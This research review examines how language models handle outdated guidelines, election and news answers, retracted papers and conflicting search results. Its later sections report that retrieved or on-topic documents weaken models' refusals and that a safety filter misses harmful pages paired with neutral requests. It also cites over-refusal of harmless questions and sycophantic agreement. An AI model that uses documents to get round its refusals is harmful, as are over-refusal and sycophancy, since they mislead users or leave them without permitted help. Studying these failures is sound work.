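A doctor reviewing a treatment decision from 2021 needs the guidelines from that year rather than today's. Guan and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish current from outdated guidelines, using 721 multiple-choice questions about guideline changes. Each question offers the current recommendation, an outdated one, two other plausible treatments and "I don't know". Without documents, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time.

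The researchers then changed only the year in the question, so that the older recommendation became the right answer. Across the models, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on current guidance.

Accuracy also declined gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidance appears less often in training text than established guidance. A model may therefore have low confidence in a revision even if the revision was published before the cutoff.

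In a stricter test, the models had to accept or reject both the old and the new recommendation for each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched at the right year in only 3.6% of cases, and 78% of its answer patterns were inconsistent. Each case required 54 answers, so a few stray errors could spoil the pattern, but a doctor who asks about one year would still have reason to doubt the reply.

### Search compared with the right edition

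Guan and colleagues also gave two models search tools for medical literature. The table shows accuracy on questions about current and past guidance. The figures without tools are higher than GPT-5's 71% above, apparently because the main results also include reshuffled versions of each question.

| Model and tools | Current guidance | Past guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no tools | 78.1% | 27.4% |
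| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5, no tools | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

Search helped with past guidance in every case, by up to 14 points, but its effect on current guidance ranged from a gain of 5.6 points to a loss of 3.2. Guan and colleagues blame conflicting search results for the losses. In their example, a question about follow-up after a stomach or bowel tumour, the model found the right guideline along with several other documents and still answered wrongly. However, the search record they print shows only the guideline's abstract and some short extracts, so the model may not have read the full recommendation.

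Giving models the revised edition directly works much better than letting them search the web. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), seven models followed newly revised guidelines 70.9% of the time on average without any documents. Web search raised that rate by 4.6 percentage points, and supplying the revised edition raised it by 15.0. Supplying the superseded edition left every model well below its rate without documents. Guidelines from the wrong region also caused a sharp drop, although they had not been superseded. This suggests that much of the damage comes from supplying a text that doesn't apply to the patient, whatever its age.

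A small study of hepatitis B found a larger benefit. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* used five invented patients for whom the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines recommend different treatments. Seven physicians rated the answers, and GPT-4's agreement with the new guideline rose from 51% to 91% when it had access to the text. Five cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but together with the larger study they suggest that models do not generally ignore updated guidance.

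Retrieval can improve a model's answers without improving the reasons it gives for them. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B to determine the stage of 1,992 cancers. Basic retrieval raised the share of correct stages from 57.6% to 59.6%, but the share with both a correct stage and a correct explanation fell from 50.7% to 47.2%. Training the model on questions about revised guidelines raised the share of correct stages to 64.8% and the share with both correct to 59.6%.

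Current evidence can also make a model more likely to agree with bad advice. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) paired 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes with altered versions that imitate outdated advice. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current versions but rejected only 39.5% of the altered ones. When Llama-3-8B endorsed at least one version of a recommendation, it endorsed both versions 45% of the time without retrieval and 70% of the time with current guidance in the prompt.

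These contradictions probably result largely from a general tendency to agree, since a model that endorsed everything would score 100% on current advice and zero on the rest. The researchers wrote the "outdated" versions themselves, so the test measures whether models reject wrong advice more than whether they remember real earlier guidelines.

### How a partial update could hurt a patient

In the rectal cancer example, an answer that leaves out the condition of a complete response could lead someone with a remaining tumour to forgo surgery. For a complete response, the 2021 guideline cites criteria that require no tumour that a doctor can feel or see during an examination, and no remaining tumour or suspicious lymph nodes on a scan.

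Leaving out the follow-up could be dangerous too. In an international register of more than 1,000 patients on watch-and-wait, the tumour grew back within two years in about a quarter of cases. *Modern Approaches to Rectal Cancer* (2025) reports that surgery was still feasible for most of these patients, but doctors have to find the regrowth first.

An answer that keeps the old restriction could cause a different kind of harm by leading a patient to have surgery without hearing about the alternative. According to the 2021 guideline, more than half of patients with a permanent colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, have lasting problems such as sexual or urinary dysfunction, and 40% of patients who keep normal bowel continuity report a significantly lower quality of life.

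An outdated step can also delay treatment. Huang and colleagues give the example of an inoperable thyroid cancer that has spread locally. The newest US guidance favours immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment, whereas the earlier routine included a whole-body scan with radioactive iodine. They add that a confident explanation can make such an error harder to notice.

A doctor might catch these errors before they affect a patient, by noticing a missing condition or checking the guideline. None of these studies followed patients or recorded what doctors did with the answers. Such evidence is rare for medical language models. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* (2026) cites a survey that screened 4,609 papers and found only 19 prospective randomised controlled trials.

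## News and voting answers from assistants that can search the web

In the clinical tests, the researchers knew which texts each model had received. Someone testing a public assistant usually sees only the question, the answer and perhaps some links. The assistant may have searched the web or answered from training, and the same search can return different pages a day later. Tests of public assistants are therefore better at showing how often people get wrong answers than why.

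### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

Voting information goes out of date with each election. A 2024 page that gives Election Day as 5 November matches a voter's question just as well as a 2026 page that gives 3 November. Local rules are harder to get right because, as the research group ISD notes in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), they differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. The nonprofit States United warns in *AI and Elections* that a voter who gets the wrong year or an outdated source can miss a deadline. In the group's tests, ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

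*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a much larger test commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. It covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked about candidates and voting rules in 63 close races. By late October 2026 they had collected 151,872 answers.

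In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or factually wrong. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven products gave the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. The researchers judged that 5.9% of the answers could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going to vote on the wrong day or skipping a required step. This figure measures possible harm and doesn't show how many people lost a vote.

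Gardner's 13.9% includes both outdated answers and answers that were never right, so it is an upper limit for the outdated ones. For the same voting questions, the products refused, returned an error or gave no answer in 32% of Spanish replies, compared with 14% of English ones.

The rates may also depend on whether the researchers used the public app or a developer interface, through which programs send questions straight to the model. Gardner doesn't say which they used, and some safeguards exist only in the app. In early 2024 Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced a trial in which election questions to Claude would trigger a pop-up linking to TurboVote, a voting information site. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, the company's reason was that it did not train the model often enough to give real-time information about specific elections. A program that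 calls the model directly would not show the pop-up, and the same could be true of newer safeguards. If the researchers used the developer interface, the error rate they measured for Claude may therefore be higher than the rate app users would see. Separate rates for the two interfaces would show whether it is.

In mid-October, Anthropic announced that Claude would draw on a database of voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). Some of the October answers probably came before that change, so the timing may matter too. Democracy Works also has a partnership to supply OpenAI with current election information. A maintained database should help when an assistant would otherwise rely on its training or on old web pages, if the question triggers the lookup and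 the database is up to date.

Errors in October matter because far more people ask about voting as the election approaches. In a one-week sample, about 0.5% of US conversations in the Claude app concerned elections or voting (Anthropic, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026). On Election Day, the share was above 5% (Anthropic, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

*Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports a much higher error rate from another test. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 news questions, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Gardner's comparable figure, for clear factual errors across all questions, is 5.1%. The tests used different questions, covered only some of the same products, and probably applied different standards,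 so neither figure is a general error rate for chatbots on elections.

### News questions in 14 languages

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, reports the largest test of news answers covered here. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. They rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions to a broadcaster's reporting.

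They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common fault and accounted for most of the difference between the assistants.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The 45% is a poor measure of how often the assistants misinformed people, because an answer can be true and still have a broken or irrelevant link. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of the answers, but the EBU (2025) counts invented details as well as outdated information among them. As in the voting test, the 20% is therefore only an upper limit on the share of answers that were seriously out of date.

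Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake had struck in March, and reports from its first days, with much lower figures, were still online when the broadcasters put the question to the assistants. The EBU and BBC conclude that assistants struggle with fast-moving stories. But "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" was also among the questions that caused the most trouble, with problems in 40% of answers, and it is difficult because it calls for judgement rather than up-to-date information.

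The wording of the questions may also have influenced the results. Each question began with a request such as "Use DW sources where possible" (DW is Germany's international broadcaster). This probably encouraged the assistants to search, but it may also have led them to fewer pages than an ordinary user's question would, and made sourcing errors more likely.

The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC test, published in February 2025. In the BBC's part of the research, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Refusals fell from 3% in the first test to 0.5% of all the questions in the second. In October 2025 the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The EBU's figures describe free products from the middle of 2025, and the newer voting test is better evidence about current ones.

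### Retracted papers

Journals retract, or withdraw, papers, often because of serious errors or misconduct. A retracted paper isn't always outdated evidence in the strict sense, since its findings may never have been right, but it causes a similar problem because copies stay in circulation and may not mention the retraction.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models could not search the web. GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered in 82% of cases that the article had not been retracted, compared with 84% for Gemma 3 27B and 88% for DeepSeek R1 72B.

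The models almost never made the opposite mistake, so they were not simply guessing. For 34,070 unretracted articles, Thelwall counted 28 false claims of retraction when the models saw titles and abstracts, and 55 when they saw the full text. The models seem to treat a paper as unretracted unless they recall a retraction, which is sensible when retractions are rare but does little to protect someone who asks about a retracted paper. Even when a model correctly reported a retraction, the reasons it gave were often wrong.

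Thelwall tested whether models recognise retracted papers, but not whether a chatbot relies on them when it answers a medical question. Relying on a retracted paper could be more or less common than failing to recognise one, because an assistant that searches might find the retraction notice or might find only a copy of the paper.

### Tracing an outdated answer to its cause

Suppose someone asked an assistant with web search in June 2025 who the pope was, and it answered "Francis". Francis had died on 21 April, and the cardinals had elected Leo XIV on 8 May. The assistant may have answered from training without searching. It may also have searched and found only pages from before Francis's death, or found articles about both popes and relied on an old one. The first problem calls for triggering a search more often, the second for improving the search, and the third for improving how the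 model reads the results.

Someone with access to the assistant's records could tell these causes apart in four steps:

1. Check that the answer was once correct, and find out when it stopped being so. If it was never correct, the error has another cause.
2. Look for a search in the records. If the assistant made none and had no stored notes, the answer came from training.
3. Read the text that the search passed to the model. If it contains only the old fact, the search failed, or nobody had published the new fact where the search could find it.
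4. If the text contains both facts, remove the old one and ask again several times. If the model now gives the current answer, the old text had misled it. If it still names Francis, its training is the more likely cause.

The third step requires the exact text the model received, because the page may have changed since the assistant read it, and the model may have received only an extract. People outside the company rarely have this text, but they can compare answers with search on and off if the product allows it. If the assistant gives the same outdated answer with search off, its training could have produced the original answer, but the retrieved text may still have been the cause.

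Only the errors in Thelwall's study can be clearly classified under this scheme. The models could not search the web, so their wrong answers came from what they had or hadn't learned in training.

Gardner's figures aren't enough to tell whether a voting error came from training or from retrieved pages. The test collected 1,571,181 citations, about ten for each answer, which suggests that the products usually searched. But that is an average over seven products, so one of them may often not have searched, and the total doesn't show which pages led to a wrong deadline. If part of the Claude test ran without search, some of Claude's errors came from training. If search was on, old pages or a mixture of old and new ones are more likely causes, and HoH and StaleBench show that models can follow the old text in such a mixture.

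The journalists who reviewed the news answers checked whether the cited sources supported each claim, but a citation doesn't reliably show what the model read. In one answer, Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to Radio France but linked to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. Because 31% of answers had significant sourcing problems, anyone who used the links to reconstruct the search would often be misled.

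### Five ways search results can relate to each other

When a search returns different answers, an assistant first has to work out why they differ. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, using 458 questions and about nine real Google results for each. Two annotators categorised each question by why its results differed, and a third reviewed their decision. The assistant is expected to respond differently in each category.

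| Category | Questions | Example | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the *Titanic* set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Summarise the debate neutrally |
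| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Give priority to the up-to-date answer |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the inaccurate source |

In the outdated category, a model may mention older figures as long as it identifies them as older. For example, one answer passed after stating that 279 people had visited the International Space Station by March 2024 and listing earlier totals with their dates. Another answer gave 258 as of May 2022 and added that "other sources" said more than 260. It failed because it presented an old count as one side of a disagreement.

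The researchers chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts, so 62 out of 458 is not an estimate of how often ordinary searches return outdated pages. Five cases of misinformation are also too few to measure how models handle it.

Models often named the wrong category. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 65.3% of the time, GPT-4o 59.2% and Qwen 2.5 72B 53.1%. Answering "no conflict" every time would have scored 35%.

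Cattan and colleagues then asked the models to answer the questions and measured how often the answers showed the expected behaviour. With an ordinary prompt, the rates ranged from 59.4% to 68.3%. Asking the models to name the category before answering raised the rates by 9 points on average, and supplying the annotators' category raised them by 24 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, and its grades matched human judgements on 89% of a sample of 100.

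The average hides where the improvement came from. These are the rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning on:

| Category | Ordinary prompt | Model names the category first | Correct category supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

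This model's whole net gain from being told the category came from disputes, where it had often given only one side or strongly favoured one. For outdated information and misinformation together, the gain was 1.6 points, which is a single answer in a group this small. About a fifth of the answers in that group still failed when the model was given the correct category.

When the researchers read a sample of the failures, they found that with outdated results the model frequently hedged or listed several possible answers. Naming the problem may have helped so little because following the old page was not the main fault. Across all the questions with one correct answer, this model included that answer about 91% of the time with the ordinary prompt. Giving a user three numbers when they asked for one causes a different problem from giving them only the old number, although both count as failures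 here.

### Why the newest page is not always right

Always preferring the newest page would work for the space station question, but not for disputed questions. If one article reports that fasting helped patients with diabetes and a later one advises them against it, the later article doesn't make the earlier one obsolete. An assistant that followed the newest page would present one side as settled and might reverse its answer when the next article appeared. Similarly, a small trial from this year doesn't cancel a larger one from five years ago. A revised guideline does replace the old version when its publisher has withdrawn that version.

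A web page's publication date may not help identify misinformation. Season 5 of *Prison Break* began on 4 April 2017 and ended on 30 May, but one page wrongly gave the end date as the release date. The release date will never change, so a newer page is no more likely to have it right.

An assistant that always preferred the newest page would also favor whoever published last. ISD warns that people can exploit data voids, topics with little authoritative information, to influence chatbots. If someone posted a false notice this morning that a polling place had moved, the assistant would choose it over the county's correct page from last month. Misleading dates can cause the same error without any intent to deceive, as when agents followed an old note with a false later date.

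Recency is a good guide when a fact changes over time, or when the body responsible for a rule has replaced its own earlier statement. For a registration deadline, an assistant should therefore first find the office that runs the election and then use its latest statement about that election. The assistant would still give the wrong date if the office had not updated its website. A newer page from someone else that gives a different date is a reason to check with the office before repeating that date.

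## Safety tuning when documents are supplied

Safety tuning trains a model to refuse harmful requests, mostly using prompts without retrieved documents. If a document can make a model abandon a correct answer, it might also make the model abandon a refusal. Both failures could come from a general tendency to go along with the prompt. HoH's "harmful" answers don't show whether either is true, because they are wrong answers to harmless questions.

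### Unsafe answers from safe documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions. The questions covered 16 kinds of risk, from malware to tailored financial advice, and the researchers assumed that a model should refuse all of them. Each model answered each question once without documents and once with five Wikipedia paragraphs, chosen by BM25, and an instruction to use only those paragraphs. The researchers used Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect unsafe text, to judge the answers.

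Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently when given documents, mostly for the worse. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and to 9.2% with them. Letting the models use their own knowledge as well as the documents made almost no difference.

Wikipedia describes many dangerous things, but two models that checked the retrieved paragraphs agreed on an unsafe one in only 5.3% of the sets of five. Unsafe source text therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the unsafe answers. The table shows how often some of the tested models gave such answers.

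| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

About 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers with retrieval came from sets of safe documents, but mainly because nearly all the sets were safe. The rise from 0.3% to 7.9% is better evidence. Some of the "safe" sets may also have contained material useful for unsafe answers, because a paragraph counted as unsafe only if both checking models flagged it.

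### The model, the documents and the topic

An and colleagues tested three explanations for the increase. The first was that retrieval amplifies weaknesses the model already has. This fits most of the results, since the models ranked in a similar order with and without documents. The second was that unsafe documents cause unsafe answers. Such documents raised the rate sharply but were too rare to account for most of the increase.

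The third factor was the model's ability to use documents. Gemma-7B's safety looks unaffected by retrieval, but the model also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the supplied paragraphs. Its apparent safety therefore comes partly from failing to use the documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy on those harmless questions and the lowest rate of unsafe answers with documents, so a model can use documents well and still refuse harmful questions.

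In some of the unsafe answers the researchers read, the model put harmless information to a harmful use, for example by turning a text on how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. In others, it added dangerous details from its own knowledge, although the instructions told it to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that summarising sources differs too much from the situations in safety training for the refusals to carry over, but they did not test this. The instruction changed along with the documents, so it could have caused part of the effect.

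Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, kept the instruction the same and changed the topic of the supplied page. They scored answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Across eight open models, a page on the same topic as the harmful request raised the average score by 0.45, even when the page argued against the act or warned of its dangers. An unrelated page lowered the score by 0.10, so the instruction alone can't explain the increase. The increase was much smaller in some commercial models (0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet) but reached 0.39 and 0.61 in two Gemini models.

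Stored notes can have a similar effect. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents that responded safely until they retrieved a harmless record of an earlier task.

### Four conditions in RAG-Safety-Bench

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, published a more controlled test in September 2026. They chose the documents themselves, so the quality of a retriever could not affect the result, and compared four conditions:

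- no documents;
- "oracle" documents, one of which contains the answer to the harmful question;
- on-topic documents that do not contain the answer;
- random documents on harmless subjects.

The main test used five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 346 questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written from Wikipedia articles. An answer counted as unsafe if at least two of three judging models flagged it.

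All five models gave the most unsafe answers with oracle documents and the fewest with random ones. On-topic documents without the answer clearly increased unsafe answers only in Qwen2.5-7B. The increase in Phi-4-14B was slight, and the other three models gave about as many unsafe answers as they did without documents, or fewer.

The researchers separately measured how often the models answered the harmful questions accurately:

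| Model | No documents | Oracle | On-topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These figures are higher than the rates of unsafe answers, partly because some accurate answers described only historical events. On-topic documents raised Qwen's accuracy by just 1.4 points, so many of its additional unsafe answers probably lacked the specific information the question asked for.

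The results confirm that safe documents can lead to unsafe answers, but suggest that this depends heavily on the model. Llama-3-8B was one of the clearest examples in the earlier study, while its successor Llama-3.1-8B showed no such effect in RAG-Safety-Bench. The two studies also used different questions. RAG-Safety-Bench separates documents that contain the answer from those that don't more strictly, and some of the earlier study's "safe" paragraphs might have counted as oracle documents under its criteria.

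The results with random documents show that a longer prompt alone does not weaken refusals. However, models given random documents often declined because the documents lacked the information, so they might have answered if the documents had contained it. Poor reading can't explain the other results, since all five models answered 82% to 92% of harmless questions correctly when they had the right document.

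The results only partly supported the earlier finding that the safest models without documents are also the safest with them. Phi-4 and Llama were the two safest both with and without documents, but Qwen went from third safest without documents to least safe with oracle or on-topic ones. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

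### The untested effect of a document's age

Neither study varied the age of the documents, so neither shows that outdated evidence weakens refusals. An and colleagues used a single copy of Wikipedia from June 2024, and RAG-Safety-Bench varies the documents' content but not their dates. The earlier study mentions collections that change over time, such as news archives, only as a subject for future work.

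A direct test could pair each harmful question with an old and a new revision of the same article, matched for length and detail. Swapping their dates would show whether a model responds to the date or to the text. The difference between revisions would probably be small, because both have the same topic, and topic is what mattered in the experiments by Nawal and colleagues. This is a guess from related evidence, and a revision that removed dangerous details could give a different result.

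The two failures also seem to work in nearly opposite ways. When an outdated guideline misleads a model, the wrong advice comes from the document and replaces correct information the model learned in training. In unsafe answers that follow a safe document, the dangerous details often come from the model's training, and the document only introduces the topic. The failures may share a cause, since in both cases a relevant text makes the model more likely to answer. But a model that relied strictly on its documents would give fewer unsafe answers of this kind and more outdated ones.

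Better retrieval may not solve both problems either. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that a single retrieved document was enough to weaken refusals. Raising the retriever's success rate from 16.8% to 49.7% did not prevent this.

### Why withdrawn advice can pass a safety check

Refusal training may also fail to catch advice that has been withdrawn, though no experiment has tested this directly. Suppose a heart patient asks about routine beta-blocker treatment, which guidelines now recommend for fewer patients, and the assistant retrieves the older guideline. The question is ordinary and the document comes from a medical authority, so a model trained to spot harmful requests would have no reason to refuse. The danger is that the guideline is out of date.

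An experiment by Nawal and colleagues gives this some indirect support. They had a safety filter, Llama Guard 3, judge requests together with the pages retrieved for them. It flagged 86.1% of the pairs when the request was openly harmful, but only 35.0% when a neutral request accompanied the same pages. It flagged none of 488 harmless pairs. A filter that responds mainly to the request is unlikely to flag a patient's question about a common drug.

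One objection is that some safety policies restrict medical, legal or financial advice regardless of its accuracy. A model that refused all such questions would never repeat withdrawn recommendations, but it would also withhold current ones.

The safety benchmarks offer little evidence on such cases. The 2025 study classifies the unauthorised practice of law as a risk, so correct legal advice could count as unsafe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out medical and legal advice because whether it is harmful depends too much on context.

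### Documents that discourage abstention

As in HoH, models abstain less when they have documents. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. The rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Part of this drop is desirable, since many of the documents contained the answer. But even when the documents were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

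Under the paper's definition, a context is sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. The 30-day refund page is therefore still sufficient on its own after the shop changes the limit to 60 days. If the context also includes the new 60-day page and neither page is dated, the contradiction makes the context insufficient. Dates that show which rule applies to the purchase would presumably make it sufficient again.

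Joren and colleagues built a system that uses this label and the model's confidence to decide when to abstain. It raised the share of the models' answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. They did not test it on superseded documents. The system might abstain when given two undated refund pages, but for a single outdated page the label would favour answering.

Models handle contradictions poorly even when they are explicitly allowed to abstain. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) altered documents so that they no longer supported a clear answer, for example by giving a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. A model had to abstain and name the right reason. The top score was 73.0% with one document and 47.4% with several. GPT-4o rarely missed a defect in the single-document test, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

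Training a model to abstain on every contradiction would make it withhold answers it could give when some of the evidence is outdated. If two revenue figures are for different years, the model should answer with the figure for the year in question. It should abstain only when nothing in the context or its own knowledge shows which figure applies.

Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably help models abstain. In *RefusalBench*, extra reasoning improved Claude Sonnet 4's abstentions by less than one point. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that training models to reason worsened abstention by 24% on average across 20 datasets, which include questions about outdated information but also many other kinds. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can recognize internally that a question has no answer and still fail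 to abstain.

### How scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common benchmarks encourage guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. The argument also applies to models with retrieval, because guessing can still raise the score when the search finds no certain answer.

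They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question's instructions and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model scores best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. HoH's rule, which subtracts one point for a wrong answer, corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

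Suppose an assistant has only the 30-day refund page and estimates a 70% chance that it is still current. Answering "30 days" has an expected score of 0.7 under ordinary scoring and 0.4 under HoH's rule, so the assistant should answer under both. With a 90% threshold, a wrong answer loses nine points and the expected score is −2, so the assistant should abstain.

The calculation helps only if the assistant recognises that the page might be outdated. If it is 99% confident that the page is correct, it will answer even with a 90% threshold. The models in the date experiment by Ahmed and colleagues rarely inferred from dates alone that guidance had changed, so a penalty for errors might not have made them more cautious. Kalai and colleagues offer a mathematical argument about incentives, but did not train models under different scoring rules to test whether this reduced reliance on outdated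 documents.

### Whether post-training makes models defer

Post-training, which includes instruction tuning and safety tuning, may be why models defer to documents, since it teaches them to follow instructions and please users. One way to test this is to compare a base model, which has had only the first phase of training, with its instruction-tuned version.

Ahmed and colleagues made this comparison as an exploratory test on 36 medical questions that the models answered correctly without documents, and found no stable result. For Qwen, outdated documents overturned 56% of the correct answers in one version and 47% in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. For Llama, the rates were 61% and 39%, but the difference had gone the other way in an earlier selection of questions. They draw no conclusion about whether post-training creates the problem. They also found that instructing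 a model to follow the document increases errors, but this doesn't settle the question because they compared prompts given to the same models.

In *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), instruction-tuned models followed a short, unsupported falsehood less often than their base versions did, and some more often declined to give either the true or the false answer. When the falsehood came in a coherent passage with evidence, both kinds of model followed it in 88% to 100% of cases, so post-training doesn't seem necessary for a model to follow a convincing document. A superseded guideline usually resembles such a passage more than a short, unsupported claim, although the short sentences in the medical test still misled instruction-tuned models.

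Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, gives some reason to suspect post-training anyway. Developers often train models on human ratings, and people prefer answers that agree with them, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, which could discourage replies such as "30 days, but this page may be out of date". But most of this evidence concerns agreeing with a user's opinion, which is different from relying on a retrieved document.

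Some post-training also improves abstention. In *RefusalBench*, one family of open models abstained correctly more often after training on pairs of better and worse answers than after training on example answers alone. The 7-billion-parameter model gained the most, more than tripling its rate of correct abstention, but even the largest model in the family reached only 19.3%.

### The usefulness of trusting documents

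The strongest reason not to train this deference away is that retrieval depends on it. When Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models the current medical document instead of the outdated one, no correct answer became wrong. Four of the models answered all 87 questions correctly, and the other two each got 86 right. A model that distrusted every document that contradicted its training would have missed most of these corrections.

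*Task Matters* concludes that models do badly if they either always follow the context or rely only on what they learned in training. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) similarly describes a preference for supplied text as valuable when the text is up to date, but insufficient when its quality varies. It proposes making a model's reliance on context adjustable, but something would still have to indicate when to lower it. A document's relevance can't indicate this, because an outdated rule is usually as relevant as the current one.

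This trade-off is easier to avoid for refusals. A model can trust a document about explosives and still decline to help someone build a bomb, because the refusal depends on the request and not on whether the document is true. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to doing both in the 2025 study. Outdated evidence is harder to handle because the model has to decide whether to believe the document.
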